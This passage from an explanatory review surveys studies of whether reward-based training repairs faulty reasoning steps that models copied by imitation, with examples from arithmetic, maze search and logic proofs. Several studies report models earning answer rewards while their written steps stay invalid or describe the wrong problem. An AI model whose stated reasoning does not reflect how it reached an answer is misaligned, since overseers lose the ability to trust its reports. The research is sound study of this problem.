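| Response | Advantage when the answer decides | Advantage if the faulty trace counted as wrong |
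|---|---|---|
| Two sound traces | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| Faulty trace with the right answer | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Five traces with wrong answers | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The problem is worst on hard questions. If the only right answer in a group comes from a faulty trace, that trace gets a large boost because success is rare. A grader that checked the steps would fail every response, so none would get a boost. *ProcessBench* also found that right answers most often come with faulty steps on hard questions.

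### Methods the student never tries

Rewards can reinforce a valid method only if the student sometimes uses it. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves that a correct trace outside the sampled group gets no direct boost from the rewards, even in full GRPO, which limits each update and penalizes drifting from the reference model. Lowering the probability of wrong traces leaves more probability for all other traces, whether their methods are valid or not.

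A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice, whether the student samples a valid method depends on training time and chance. If a student uses the valid method once in 1,000 attempts, that method will appear in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts. Imitation can cause this problem by teaching one invalid method so consistently that the student almost never tries another.

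Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, agree that training with right-or-wrong rewards often just makes a model's existing solutions more likely, especially when the training set is narrow and the traces are short. But they argue that it can also lead to solutions the original model would almost never write. Checking a step is often easier than producing one, so a model that can do both may learn to try something, find the mistake, and try again. Longer chains of attempts succeed more often, so training reinforces them, and the model can eventually solve problems that it couldn't solve in a single attempt.

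Checking its answers could help a student remove faults that lead to wrong answers, since a check that 55 − 38 is 17 and not 27 exposes the missing carry. It is less likely to help a student that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Multiplying 16 by 4 gives 64, which the student may take as confirmation that the step was correct.

### The pull of the starting model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the student close to the model it was before reinforcement learning. In two-stage training, that model has just learned the teacher's faults. The usual penalty is a weight w times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the traces the student now writes, where π is a trace's probability under the current student and π₀ is its probability under the starting model.

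*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of such training in a few lines. The student should maximize its expected reward minus the penalty, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero for each trace y, with reward R(y), gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/w + constant

Each trace's original probability is therefore multiplied by e^(R(y)/w), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Two traces with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the starting model.

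GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this holds for any value of w. Weakening the penalty doesn't help a rare valid method catch up with a common faulty one if both give right answers. In the three-kind example, with each kind's success rate as its reward, w = 1 gives 41% sound, 31% answer-breaking and 28% answer-preserving traces, while w = 0.2 gives 59%, 2% and 39%. The ratio of sound traces to those with the answer-preserving fault is 3 to 2 in both cases.

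This is compatible with the finding that the more common method takes over, because the formula describes the best possible result, and a weak penalty does little to bring the student there. With a weight of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the penalty is about 0.0007 if the student ends up with 60% sound traces and 40% faulty ones, and about 0.0016 if every trace has the answer-preserving fault. Accuracy is 90% either way, so the two results differ by less than a thousandth of a point of reward.

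*ARMOR* (2026) gives a similar explanation of why the penalty fails to preserve a variety of methods. This form of KL divergence penalizes a model for producing traces that were unlikely under the starting model, but not for losing traces that were likely. A model can therefore end up using only a few shortcuts with little penalty, if the starting model already used them.

### Breaking the stall

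The stall in the three-kind example depends on the sound method and the answer-preserving fault succeeding equally often. Adding questions on which the fault fails would end the stall. Suppose the developers add fractions like 12/24 to the training set, so that crossing out digits works only 60% of the time, while the sound method still works 90% of the time. If 60% of the traces are sound and 40% are faulty at the start, the faulty share would fall to 31% after one round, 23% after two and 8% after five.

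Even a small difference in reward can matter in the long run. Under GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, with a penalty weight of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one trace more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely at the start. Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty can't stop the best strategy from taking over when the reward gap is large enough relative to the penalty. They regard this as a failure because the model loses other useful strategies, but it would be a repair if the lost strategy were a faulty one, such as crossing out digits.

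However, the added questions can't be so difficult that the student never solves them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that, in a theoretical setting, a model learns an efficient step-by-step procedure that works on problems of any complexity if the training set includes enough simple examples, and that learning is intractable without them. To remove an answer-preserving fault, a developer would need questions that the student can solve soundly at least some of the time, but on which the fault gives a wrong answer.

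The student must also treat the new questions like the old ones. If it can tell them apart, it may learn to divide properly in 12/24 and keep crossing out the sixes in 16/64, since each method earns the full reward on its own question.

Real success rates also change during training, which could end the stall without any new questions. If practice raised the sound method's success rate to 95% while the faulty shortcut's stayed at 90%, the ratio of faulty traces to sound ones would fall, taking about 13 rounds to halve. But if the shortcut improved faster, because it has fewer steps where errors can occur, the same rewards would increase that ratio.

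## Do answers recover when the imitated steps were deliberately wrong?

If a faulty step usually ruins the answer, rewarding right answers should remove it. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this prediction in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They had a small model imitate solutions corrupted in 360 different ways, then rewarded it for right answers. Its accuracy recovered almost to the level of a model that had imitated clean solutions.

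### Six kinds of error

Misra and colleagues used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. To make the errors realistic, they took 601 wrong-answer solutions from a partly trained version of the model and sorted the mistakes by hand. Six types covered 93.51% of the solutions. They then wrote a program that inserts these types of mistake into correct GSM8K solutions.

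In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and six students have both. The question asks for the size of the class. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18, and each type of error spoils it differently:

| Error | Altered step | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 24 |
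| Wrong operator | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Right number in the wrong place | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Extra step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

The program altered either the first or the last equation and recalculated whatever came after it. Misra and colleagues also varied how the steps and the final answer went together:

- wrong steps followed by the wrong answer they lead to
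- wrong steps followed by the correct answer
- correct steps followed by a wrong answer

Finally, the share of corrupted solutions ranged from 10% to 100%, in steps of 10. Six types of error, two positions, three pairings and ten shares make 360 configurations, plus one with clean data, for a total of 361. For each configuration, a fresh copy of the model imitated the solutions and then trained with GRPO on the original GSM8K questions and answers.

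### What happened to the answers

The main score is pass@2, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly at least once in two attempts. A model with a pass@2 of 60% would answer between 37% and 60% of the questions correctly in a single attempt, on average, depending on how its successes are spread over the questions. The results followed the same pattern for other numbers of attempts, from 1 to 32.

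After imitation alone, the student trained on clean data scored 43.61%. The average score fell steadily as the share of corrupted solutions grew, reaching 13.80% when every solution was corrupt. After GRPO, the student trained on clean data scored 60.71%, and the average at every level of corruption was within half a point of that. The worst single configuration ended 1.83 points below the clean one, a difference of about 24 questions out of 1,319.

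This counts as full answer recovery, and it is unlikely to be luck, because none of the 360 students trained on corrupted steps ended far below the student trained on clean steps.

The fall before GRPO is harder to interpret. Training on correct steps with a wrong answer lowered the score most, followed by wrong steps with a wrong answer, then wrong steps with a right answer. A student that has learned to derive 18 and then write some other number scores zero, although its reasoning may be sound. To recover, it only has to learn to copy its own result. Part of the drop to 13.80%, and part of the recovery, therefore comes from changes in the last line rather than in the reasoning.

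Some types of error were also more consistent than others. The program drew invented numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, so no particular wrong number became likely, and these errors reduced accuracy more slowly than the others. Partly randomized digits similarly did little harm to Li and colleagues' students. But the wrong-operator error always swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division, so a student that imitated only such solutions could learn a systematic error. That student also recovered, which is better evidence for unlearning than the recovery from random numbers.

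### Faults that the reward could see

This recovery is expected under the success-rate rule, because almost every inserted fault leads to a wrong answer. Misra and colleagues derived their six types of fault from solutions with wrong answers, so their list excluded faults that still give the right answer, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The GRPO stage also reused the questions from the imitation stage, now with the correct answers, so a student that had learned to answer 24 to the question about the class would get no reward for that answer.

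The pairing of wrong steps with a right answer comes closest to real training data that has passed an answer check, but its answer doesn't follow from its steps. In the corrupted data, the steps lead to 24 and the final line gives 18. In a real answer-preserving fault, the faulty steps themselves produce the right answer, as in the miscounted course programs from Chandra and colleagues' teacher model.

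A student that has imitated "24, therefore 18" can earn the reward in two ways. It can correct its steps, or it can keep writing bad steps and work out the answer without them. Both earn the full reward, so accuracy can't tell them apart, and Misra and colleagues don't report grading any steps after GRPO. Their title claims that reinforcement learning unlearns corrupted reasoning, but their measurements only establish that the answers recover. (Other researchers have checked the steps themselves, on tasks where a program can verify each one.)

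Misra and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to filter imitation data less strictly for correct steps, as long as the later answer check is reliable. Their results support this for faults that cause wrong answers, but offer little evidence either way about the faults that get past an answer filter in practice, which are the ones a stricter filter would be meant to remove. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one small model on one set of fairly easy problems.

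### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues wrote three-line "form-only" traces, which contain almost no reasoning but show the model where to put the question, the reasoning and the answer. One correct trace pairs the question 26 + 760 with the answer 786, while an incorrect one pairs 655 + 115 with 26. They trained student models on between 8 and 256 of these traces before the usual GRPO stage.

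| Imitation data | Pass@2 after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| Clean GSM8K solutions | 60.71 |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93 |
| Eight incorrect sums | 69.30 |

Training on eight incorrect sums thus prepared the model for GRPO better than training on thousands of correct solutions did. Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns form (the layout of a response) from imitation and function (the reasoning that solves the problem) from reinforcement learning. On this view, corrupted solutions do no lasting harm because their layout is intact.

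The gap of more than 8 points between eight incorrect and eight correct sums is weak evidence of a real difference. Misra and colleagues don't mention repeating runs with different random seeds, and nothing in their account explains why false sums should be better than true ones. The two kinds did not differ in a consistent direction at any other size. The advantage of the short traces over GSM8K solutions is better supported, because nearly every form-only student outscored all 361 of the others.

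But the short traces differ from the GSM8K solutions in quantity as well as content. With batches of four examples and four passes through the data, the model gets eight updates from the eight sums and about 6,900 from the GSM8K data. Misra and colleagues suggest that so much training on GSM8K's style of solution may have narrowed what the student tried during GRPO. The experiment didn't include a student that imitated just eight ordinary GSM8K solutions, which would help separate the effect of quantity from that of content.

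OLMo-2-1B also probably did not have to discover the reasoning during GRPO. It solved 21.99% of the problems in one attempt before any of this training, so it already had some of the necessary ability. GRPO may mostly have made that ability more reliable.

### How much can format explain?

The score of 35.00% without imitation is a weak baseline, which makes the form-only result look especially dramatic. The scoring program accepted an answer only if it ended the response in exactly the required pattern, and Misra and colleagues describe this model's traces as poorly formatted. Given 32 attempts per question, the same model scored 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the other students. It could evidently solve most of the problems and format the answers acceptably, but not consistently.

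In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran two controls that show how much of a gain can come from format. The main experiment compared GRPO with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. In each puzzle, the model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had to filter and transform a range of integers, then give a single number, such as a count or a sum. Both controls used GRPO with the same settings, but the rewards did not depend on whether the answer was right. One rewarded responses at random, with probability one half. The other rewarded any response that finished within the length limit and stated an explicit final answer.

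The format-only reward raised the share of sampled responses with a proper answer line from 77% to 99%, and average accuracy over eight sampled responses from 42.5% to 60.3%. When GRPO rewarded correct answers, sampled accuracy reached 70.1% to 77.1%, depending on the training questions. The format-only reward, which did not depend on correctness, therefore produced between half and two-thirds as large a gain in accuracy as rewarding correct answers.

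The results are different when the model always picks its most probable next token instead of sampling. The base model then scored 67.3%. The format-only reward lowered this to 63.7% and the random reward to 47.7%, while rewarding right answers raised it to 78.7%. Each control was a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but rewarding right answers clearly improved the score in a way that rewarding format did not.

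Misra and colleagues scored repeated attempts and checked answers more strictly than Chaudhry, whose check used the last integer in the response if it found no answer line. Format could therefore explain much of the gap between 35.00% and 69.30%. It can't explain the recovery from corrupted GSM8K solutions, because these had the same layout as the clean ones. Students that imitated them had already learned the answer format but gave wrong answers.

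Not every model needs to learn the format through imitation first. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning hardly converged without imitation, because the base model followed the task so poorly that nearly all its responses got low scores. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' Qwen model reached 58.2% on MATH problems without imitation, while a copy that first imitated R1's traces reached 55.4% after the same number of steps.

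### Wrong answers, useful habits

Two earlier experiments also found that students could imitate wrong solutions and still do well after reinforcement learning. Both relied heavily on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models with the same rewards. Qwen reached about 60% on Countdown and Llama only 30%. Qwen often checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts, which Llama rarely did. Gandhi and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed these habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen, and did equally well when every solution it imitated had a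 wrong answer.

They also tried solutions with empty reasoning, and others padded to normal length with placeholder text. These should have helped if imitation only had to supply the layout. Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, about the same as with no imitation, and Qwen stopped exploring the useful habits it already had. Llama needed to learn a way of searching from imitation, and Misra and colleagues' three lines provide much less than that. OLMo may have gained from those lines because it lacked even the layout, and because GSM8K problems usually require a short calculation rather than a search.

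Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, extended the comparison to eight kinds of puzzle, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one copy on each puzzle with rewards, sorted its solutions by whether the answer was right, and trained fresh copies to imitate either the right or the wrong ones. After reinforcement learning, the two groups showed the same pattern of gains and losses on seven of the eight puzzles. On Countdown, models that imitated right and wrong solutions from QwQ-32B, a much stronger model, also converged during reinforcement learning.

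These results are weaker evidence of unlearning than they seem. A failed Countdown attempt might read "30 + 25 = 55, too high; 30 + 3 = 33, close, but the 4 is left over." Every statement is true, but the search didn't reach the target. A student that imitates it learns correct arithmetic and persistence, and has few false steps to unlearn. Sorting solutions by their answers also leaves any solutions with faulty steps but correct answers in the "correct" group. Misra and colleagues' experiment is the more direct test because they know which step is false in every corrupted solution.

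### Predicting the final score

Across all their configurations, Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO. The coefficient ranged from −0.06 to 0.00, depending on the number of attempts. They cite this as further evidence that a student model's reasoning after imitation matters little for the final result.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found a much stronger relationship between accuracy after imitation and accuracy after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on traces from strong teachers, without corrupting any. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy after imitation explained 43% of the variation in final accuracy (a correlation of about 0.66). For Llama and Mistral students, the rank correlations between accuracy before and after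 reinforcement learning were between 0.69 and 0.78.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers varied different things. Most of Misra and colleagues' students were trained on the same number of solutions in the same layout, and differed only in which steps or answers were wrong. GRPO removed nearly all the effect of that difference, which left very little variation to predict. Kang and colleagues varied the number of traces, their length and the number of passes through them, and the effects of those differences remained after reinforcement learning.

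Even so, they warn against choosing a student by its accuracy after imitation. Training for up to eight passes over the same traces gave higher scores than two passes before reinforcement learning, but lower scores after it. Students that imitated only the shortest traces also scored higher before reinforcement learning than those that imitated a random selection, but lower afterward. For Qwen3-4B, imitation raised the initial score substantially, but more passes lowered the final score.

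Pass@64, the share of problems that a student solves at least once in 64 attempts, was a better predictor. Its rank correlation with final accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.98, which makes sense if rewards work mainly by making occasional successes more frequent. Chaudhry's results are consistent with this explanation. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model already solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 test problems. The models trained with GRPO solved no more than that, although they were far more reliable in a single attempt.

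### When bad imitation does lasting harm

Pass@64 also suggests that recovery should fail when imitation leaves a student with almost no right answers to reinforce. Cai and colleagues happened to produce such a case. They used search programs to generate solutions to three puzzles, with each solution including a set number of wrong turns that it then abandons. In one version they shuffled the data so that each question came with a well-formed solution to a different question. The table gives accuracy after reinforcement learning and, in brackets, the number of abandoned wrong turns that worked best.

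| Puzzle | Best number of wrong turns (%) | No wrong turns (%) | Shuffled solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D (finding a pattern in a row of cells) | 90.8 (0) | 90.8 | 0.0 |
| Countdown | 69.7 (1) | 38.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku | 28.9 (5) | 14.4 | 0.0 |

The shuffled solutions had the right layout and the right search habits, so a simple distinction between form and function can't explain why these students failed. Cai and colleagues conclude that the students had learned to associate each question with an unrelated solution so strongly that reinforcement learning couldn't undo it. The reward was 0.1 for the correct format and 0.9 for the correct answer, so a student that always writes a correctly formatted solution to the wrong puzzle earns 0.1 every time and never more.

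Misra and colleagues' worst student was nearly as weak after imitation, with a pass@2 of 0.04%, but it still recovered. One reason may be the length of training. At that success rate, about 64 of the 320,000 responses in a full GRPO run would be correct even if the student never improved, and GRPO strongly reinforces a single correct response in a group. The corrupted solutions it had imitated also stayed close to the question, usually with one equation changed and the rest following from it, so training had much less to correct.

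The amount of bad data also matters. On Countdown and Arc 1D, Cai and colleagues' student models picked up a faint reward signal if they had imitated fewer than about 5,000 shuffled solutions. Misra and colleagues used at most 256 false sums, which were almost as unrelated to their questions as the shuffled solutions were.

Correct traces can do lasting harm too. Chen and colleagues trained one student on the same 690 R1 traces, all with right answers, for 15 passes instead of the usual two. After imitation, it scored 42.6% on MATH problems, compared with 18.4% for the student trained for two passes. After reinforcement learning, the 15-pass student scored 41.6% and the two-pass student 55.4%, so choosing between them by their earlier scores would have selected the weaker one.

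Misra and colleagues' own figures fit this pattern. No type of corruption lowered a student's final accuracy by more than 1.83 points, but imitating thousands of clean GSM8K solutions instead of a few sums lowered it by about 8. In these experiments, final accuracy depended less on whether the imitated steps were correct than on whether the student could still find right answers after imitating them.

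A student's average accuracy could also return to normal while the student remained weak on rare cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic model that was trained on too few high-risk cases and is weak on them, though it performs well overall. The model may produce the behavior those cases need so rarely that reinforcement learning seldom has a chance to reward it.

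## Do the steps become valid when every step can be checked?

Misra and colleagues graded only their students' answers. In a maze, a program can also check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes and then rewarded them for correct paths. After this second stage, one model solved 99.5% of its mazes, but none of its correct paths came with a valid trace.

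### A search that a program can replay

Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid of open cells and walls. The model reads the positions of the start, goal and walls, then writes a trace and then a plan, which is a list of moves. A plan is correct if every move leads to a neighboring open cell and the last move reaches the goal, even if a shorter plan exists.

The correct traces record runs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of "open" cells, which it has found but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the number of steps taken to reach the cell to an estimate of the steps remaining (the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls). It then "closes" the open cell with the lowest total and "creates" that cell's free neighbors by adding them to the list.

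Suppose the start is (2, 2) and the goal is (5, 4). The cell (3, 2) is one step from the start and an estimated four from the goal, so the trace contains the line "create 3 2 c1 c4". The cell (1, 2) is also one step from the start, but an estimated six from the goal. A* explores (3, 2) first because its total is 5, compared with 7 for (1, 2).

The checking program replays these operations one by one. It rejects the whole trace if even one line is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. The trace must also reach the goal, and the plan must match the path that the search found. The program's list of errors doesn't include closing an open cell when another has a lower total, so a "valid" trace is a legal search but not always a perfect run of A*.

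The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so they had never seen ordinary text. Each learned to imitate solutions to 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct traces, and others from "swapped" traces, which paired each maze and its correct plan with the A* trace of a different maze. The models then trained with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes.

Valmeekam and colleagues ran this experiment on two types of maze. Wilson mazes, named after the algorithm that generates them, have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Searchformer-style mazes, named after an earlier maze-solving model, have randomly placed walls and often offer several routes.

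| Imitated traces | Mazes | Correct plans, before → after GRPO (%) | Valid traces among correct plans, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wilson | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Swapped | Wilson | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Correct | Searchformer-style | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |
| Swapped | Searchformer-style | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 |

The last column leaves out traces that came with wrong plans. The paper gives this definition for the Wilson results. Its table for the Searchformer-style students uses only the term "trace validity", but the starting figures match those in another table that includes the full definition.

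### Right plans from the wrong maze

The swapped students' plans improved a great deal, but their steps didn't improve at all. These students never wrote a valid trace, so GRPO had none to reinforce. The result shows that a model can become almost perfectly accurate while its trace describes a different maze, but not whether rewards would favor valid steps if the student sometimes produced them.

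The student models that Cai and colleagues trained on shuffled solutions never recovered, probably because the answers were shuffled too. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only the trace and kept the correct plan, so their student models could already solve most of the mazes when GRPO began.

The models trained to imitate correct traces are a better test because they produced many valid traces from the start. On Wilson mazes, GRPO raised the share of all attempts with both a correct plan and a valid trace from about 78% to 88%. On an unfamiliar type of maze, the share of correct plans that had valid traces also rose, from 87.4% to 92.9%. The paper's abstract reports that GRPO did not improve trace validity, which understates these results.

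On Searchformer-style mazes, the steps became less valid. The paper's text describes a fall to the mid-50s, but its table shows final values of 43.4% to 52.1% across five types of maze.

### Where the valid traces went

Validity among correct plans could fall even if the student wrote as many valid traces as before, because it might solve additional mazes with invalid ones. Multiplying accuracy by validity separates the two effects. Here are the results for the student that imitated correct traces, tested on Searchformer-style mazes:

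| Stage of GRPO | Correct plan, valid trace (%) | Correct plan, invalid trace (%) | Wrong plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45.6 | 10.6 | 43.8 |
| Checkpoint 70 | 53.8 | 28.6 | 17.6 |
| Checkpoint 140 | 38.7 | 50.4 | 10.9 |

In the first half of training, both kinds of correct response became more common. In the second half, accuracy rose by another 7 points, but the share of attempts with a correct plan and a valid trace fell by 15 points. The student had started making errors in traces for mazes it would have searched correctly earlier.

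A lack of valid traces can't explain this decline. When GRPO began, nearly half of the student's responses combined a correct plan with a valid trace, so most groups of 16 would have included several for the reward to reinforce.

The strict definition of validity makes the decline look more dramatic. If a trace has 500 operations and errors are independent, raising the error rate from about one in 2,400 operations to one in 600 lowers validity from 81.1% to 43.4%, even though nearly every step would still be valid. However, Valmeekam and colleagues applied the same standard before and after GRPO, so its strictness can't explain why validity fell rather than rose.

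The type of error changed too. Across all five types of maze, the share of responses with malformed traces fell from 31.1% to 21.7%, while the share whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. Some of these traces may describe a legal search but omit a "create" line, which would cause the same error. The share whose first error was entering a wall fell from 3.3% to 1.2%, compared with 34.1% for the swapped student before GRPO. The student trained on correct traces was probably still searching the right maze, but recording the search less accurately.

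Wen and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict this decline. Valid traces almost always came with correct plans, while only about 20% of invalid ones did at the start, so GRPO should have favored the valid traces. By the end, about 82% of invalid traces came with correct plans, which shrank the advantage of valid traces but didn't eliminate it, so the decline must have another cause. One candidate is the spillover that Huang and colleagues measured between similar traces.

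Another possible reason is that the reward was harder to earn with an accurate search. Before GRPO, the student that had imitated swapped traces solved 89.1% of Searchformer-style mazes, compared with 56.2% for the student that had imitated correct ones. A student may therefore have been able to earn much more reward by learning to produce the right plan despite errors in its search. On Wilson mazes, the two students started only about 3 points apart, and validity didn't fall. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't test what caused the difference, so this explanation is a conjecture.

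The steep decline also comes from a single GRPO run. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the imitation stage from different random weights but don't report GRPO results for that second copy. After imitation, its trace validity on Searchformer-style mazes was 58.9%, compared with 81.1% for the first copy. If both figures use the same definition, chance has a large effect on how valid a student's traces are before GRPO begins.

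### Students that imitated a mixture

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained students on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. These students could write both valid and irrelevant traces, so GRPO could reinforce either kind.

| Swapped traces in the data | Correct plans, before → after GRPO (%) | Valid traces among correct plans (%) | Correct plan and valid trace, share of all attempts (%) |
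|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7 → 82.5 | 84.9 → 91.9 | 55 → 76 |
| Half | 61.8 → 87.9 | 81.2 → 73.6 | 50 → 65 |
| Three quarters | 60.0 → 91.2 | 30.3 → 13.2 | 18 → 12 |

The rewards were the same in all three cases, but their effect on the steps depended on what the student had imitated. With one quarter of the traces swapped, GRPO made the steps more valid by both measures. With three quarters swapped, valid traces became rarer even though the student had been writing them in at least 18% of its attempts, so a lack of valid traces to reinforce can't explain that result either.

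The first and last rows fit the theoretical result that the more common of two equally successful methods tends to take over. The middle row fits less well, because four-fifths of that student's correct plans initially came with valid traces, yet the proportion fell. Swapped traces may have led to correct plans more reliably, as they did for the students that imitated only one kind of trace.

The student with three quarters of its traces swapped had the fewest valid traces of the three but the highest final accuracy, so a developer who compared only the answers would have chosen it.

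### Do pretrained models behave differently?

Models that start from random weights learn only from mazes, but a pretrained language model might detect that a trace describes the wrong maze, or might already be able to search. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written in English.

The pretrained model solved 100% of Wilson mazes after imitating correct traces, always with a valid trace. When it imitated swapped traces instead, it still solved 98.0%, but never with a valid trace, so pretraining didn't prevent it from learning irrelevant steps. However, a copy that imitated plans without traces solved 99.7%, so this model hardly needed a trace for the task. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't follow the fine-tuning with GRPO, so it is unknown whether a pretrained model's traces would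 decline in the same way.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested pretrained models on a task closer to ordinary use. In one of its data sets, a question lists a person's jobs with dates and asks where else the person worked during one of them. The trace has two steps that a program can check. The model first identifies how the periods of the two jobs are related, such as one falling within the other, and then finds the relevant fact in the list. Some models were trained to imitate correct steps and others incorrect ones, but the training examples always gave the right answer.

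| Student | Imitated steps | Right answers (%) | Right relation (%) | Right fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct | 52.9 | 47.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Incorrect | 63.9 | 20.4 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | 82.0 | 60.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Incorrect | 79.3 | 21.6 | 75.5 |

After imitating incorrect steps, the smaller model gave more right answers and the larger one slightly fewer, but both wrote much less accurate steps. Correct training data didn't guarantee good steps either. On another set of short reading puzzles, two student models that imitated correct traces answered 94.4% of the questions correctly but found the right supporting facts only 24.7% of the time.

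Bhambri and colleagues stopped after imitation, but their data suggest what outcome rewards might do next. For the two smaller students that imitated incorrect steps, a statistical test found no significant relationship between whether the trace was correct and whether the answer was. If there really is no relationship, correct and incorrect traces earn the same average reward, and GRPO has no reason to prefer either. (Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the two are independent, but a test that fails to find a relationship can't prove that none exists.)

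### Logic problems

In logic problems, a faulty step can easily lead to the right answer because there are so few answers to choose from. Suppose managers have access to a building and Alex isn't a manager. A model that concludes from this that Alex lacks access has made a mistake, since Alex might have access as an engineer. But if Alex does lack access, the model will still correctly answer "false" when asked whether Alex can enter.

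Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on ProverQA, a set of such problems. They left out problems whose answer was "uncertain", so a guess between true and false would be right half the time. They also trained a copy with a reward that was highest only if a formal prover could verify every step. The table shows results on the hard problems:

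| Training | Right answers (%) | Right answers with sound reasoning (%) | Sound share of right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 9.0 | 20 |
| GRPO, answer reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 24 |
| GRPO, reward for verified steps | 93.0 | 76.1 | 82 |

The answer reward more than doubled the share of sound solutions, so some of the reasoning improved. But most of the additional right answers came from unsound reasoning, and the share of right answers with sound reasoning hardly changed. The last row shows that a model of this size could learn to write sound solutions to these problems, so limited ability doesn't explain the results in the second row.

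Chen and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge soundness in all three cases, because the prover could check only the parts of a solution written in formal notation. Their experiment also had no imitation stage, so the faulty steps came from the model under study and were not copied from a teacher.

They repeated the comparison on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. With eight people there are 256 possible answers, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. The model trained on answers still solved 94.3% of these puzzles, but the judge accepted its reasoning in only 47.9%. So lucky guesses alone can't explain how often the model gave right answers with unsound reasoning.

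In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a formal check to grade the steps themselves. On ProverQA, their models wrote each step with its premises, its conclusion and the logical rule that connected them. A solver then tested whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion was false. If they couldn't, the conclusion followed. When the researchers repeated more than 30,000 of these checks with a second solver, its results never contradicted the first solver's.

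One version of the training based the reward only on the final answer and credited only the steps that answer relied on. Qwen3-8B then answered 90.3% of the hard problems correctly, and 82.5% of its steps followed from their premises, but it correctly applied the rule it named in only 57.7% of steps. Adding the formal checks to the reward raised the share of steps that followed from their premises to 93.6% and the share that correctly applied the named rule to 90.2%, while accuracy rose only to 92.6%.

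At a rate of 82.5% per step, only about 32% of six-step proofs would be free of errors, if errors are independent. This comparison covers only the end of training, so it shows the errors that remained after training with the answer reward, but not whether the reward made the steps better or worse.

### When the steps improve

Some studies report clearer improvements. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compared imitation of reasoning traces with RLVR in 7-billion-parameter models that had to work out probabilities. RLVR was generally more effective at reducing mistakes in deriving probabilities, copying values and doing arithmetic, with the largest difference in the derivations. Such mistakes usually change the final number, so the success-rate rule predicts that rewards should help reduce them.

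*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) also found improvement on GSM8K, especially on problems that the model solved only after RLVR. It used a language model to check individual steps for logical errors, which tests whether the steps are consistent with each other. The paper warns that a consistent trace can still be invalid as a whole. For example, a solution could apply the wrong price to every item without contradicting itself.

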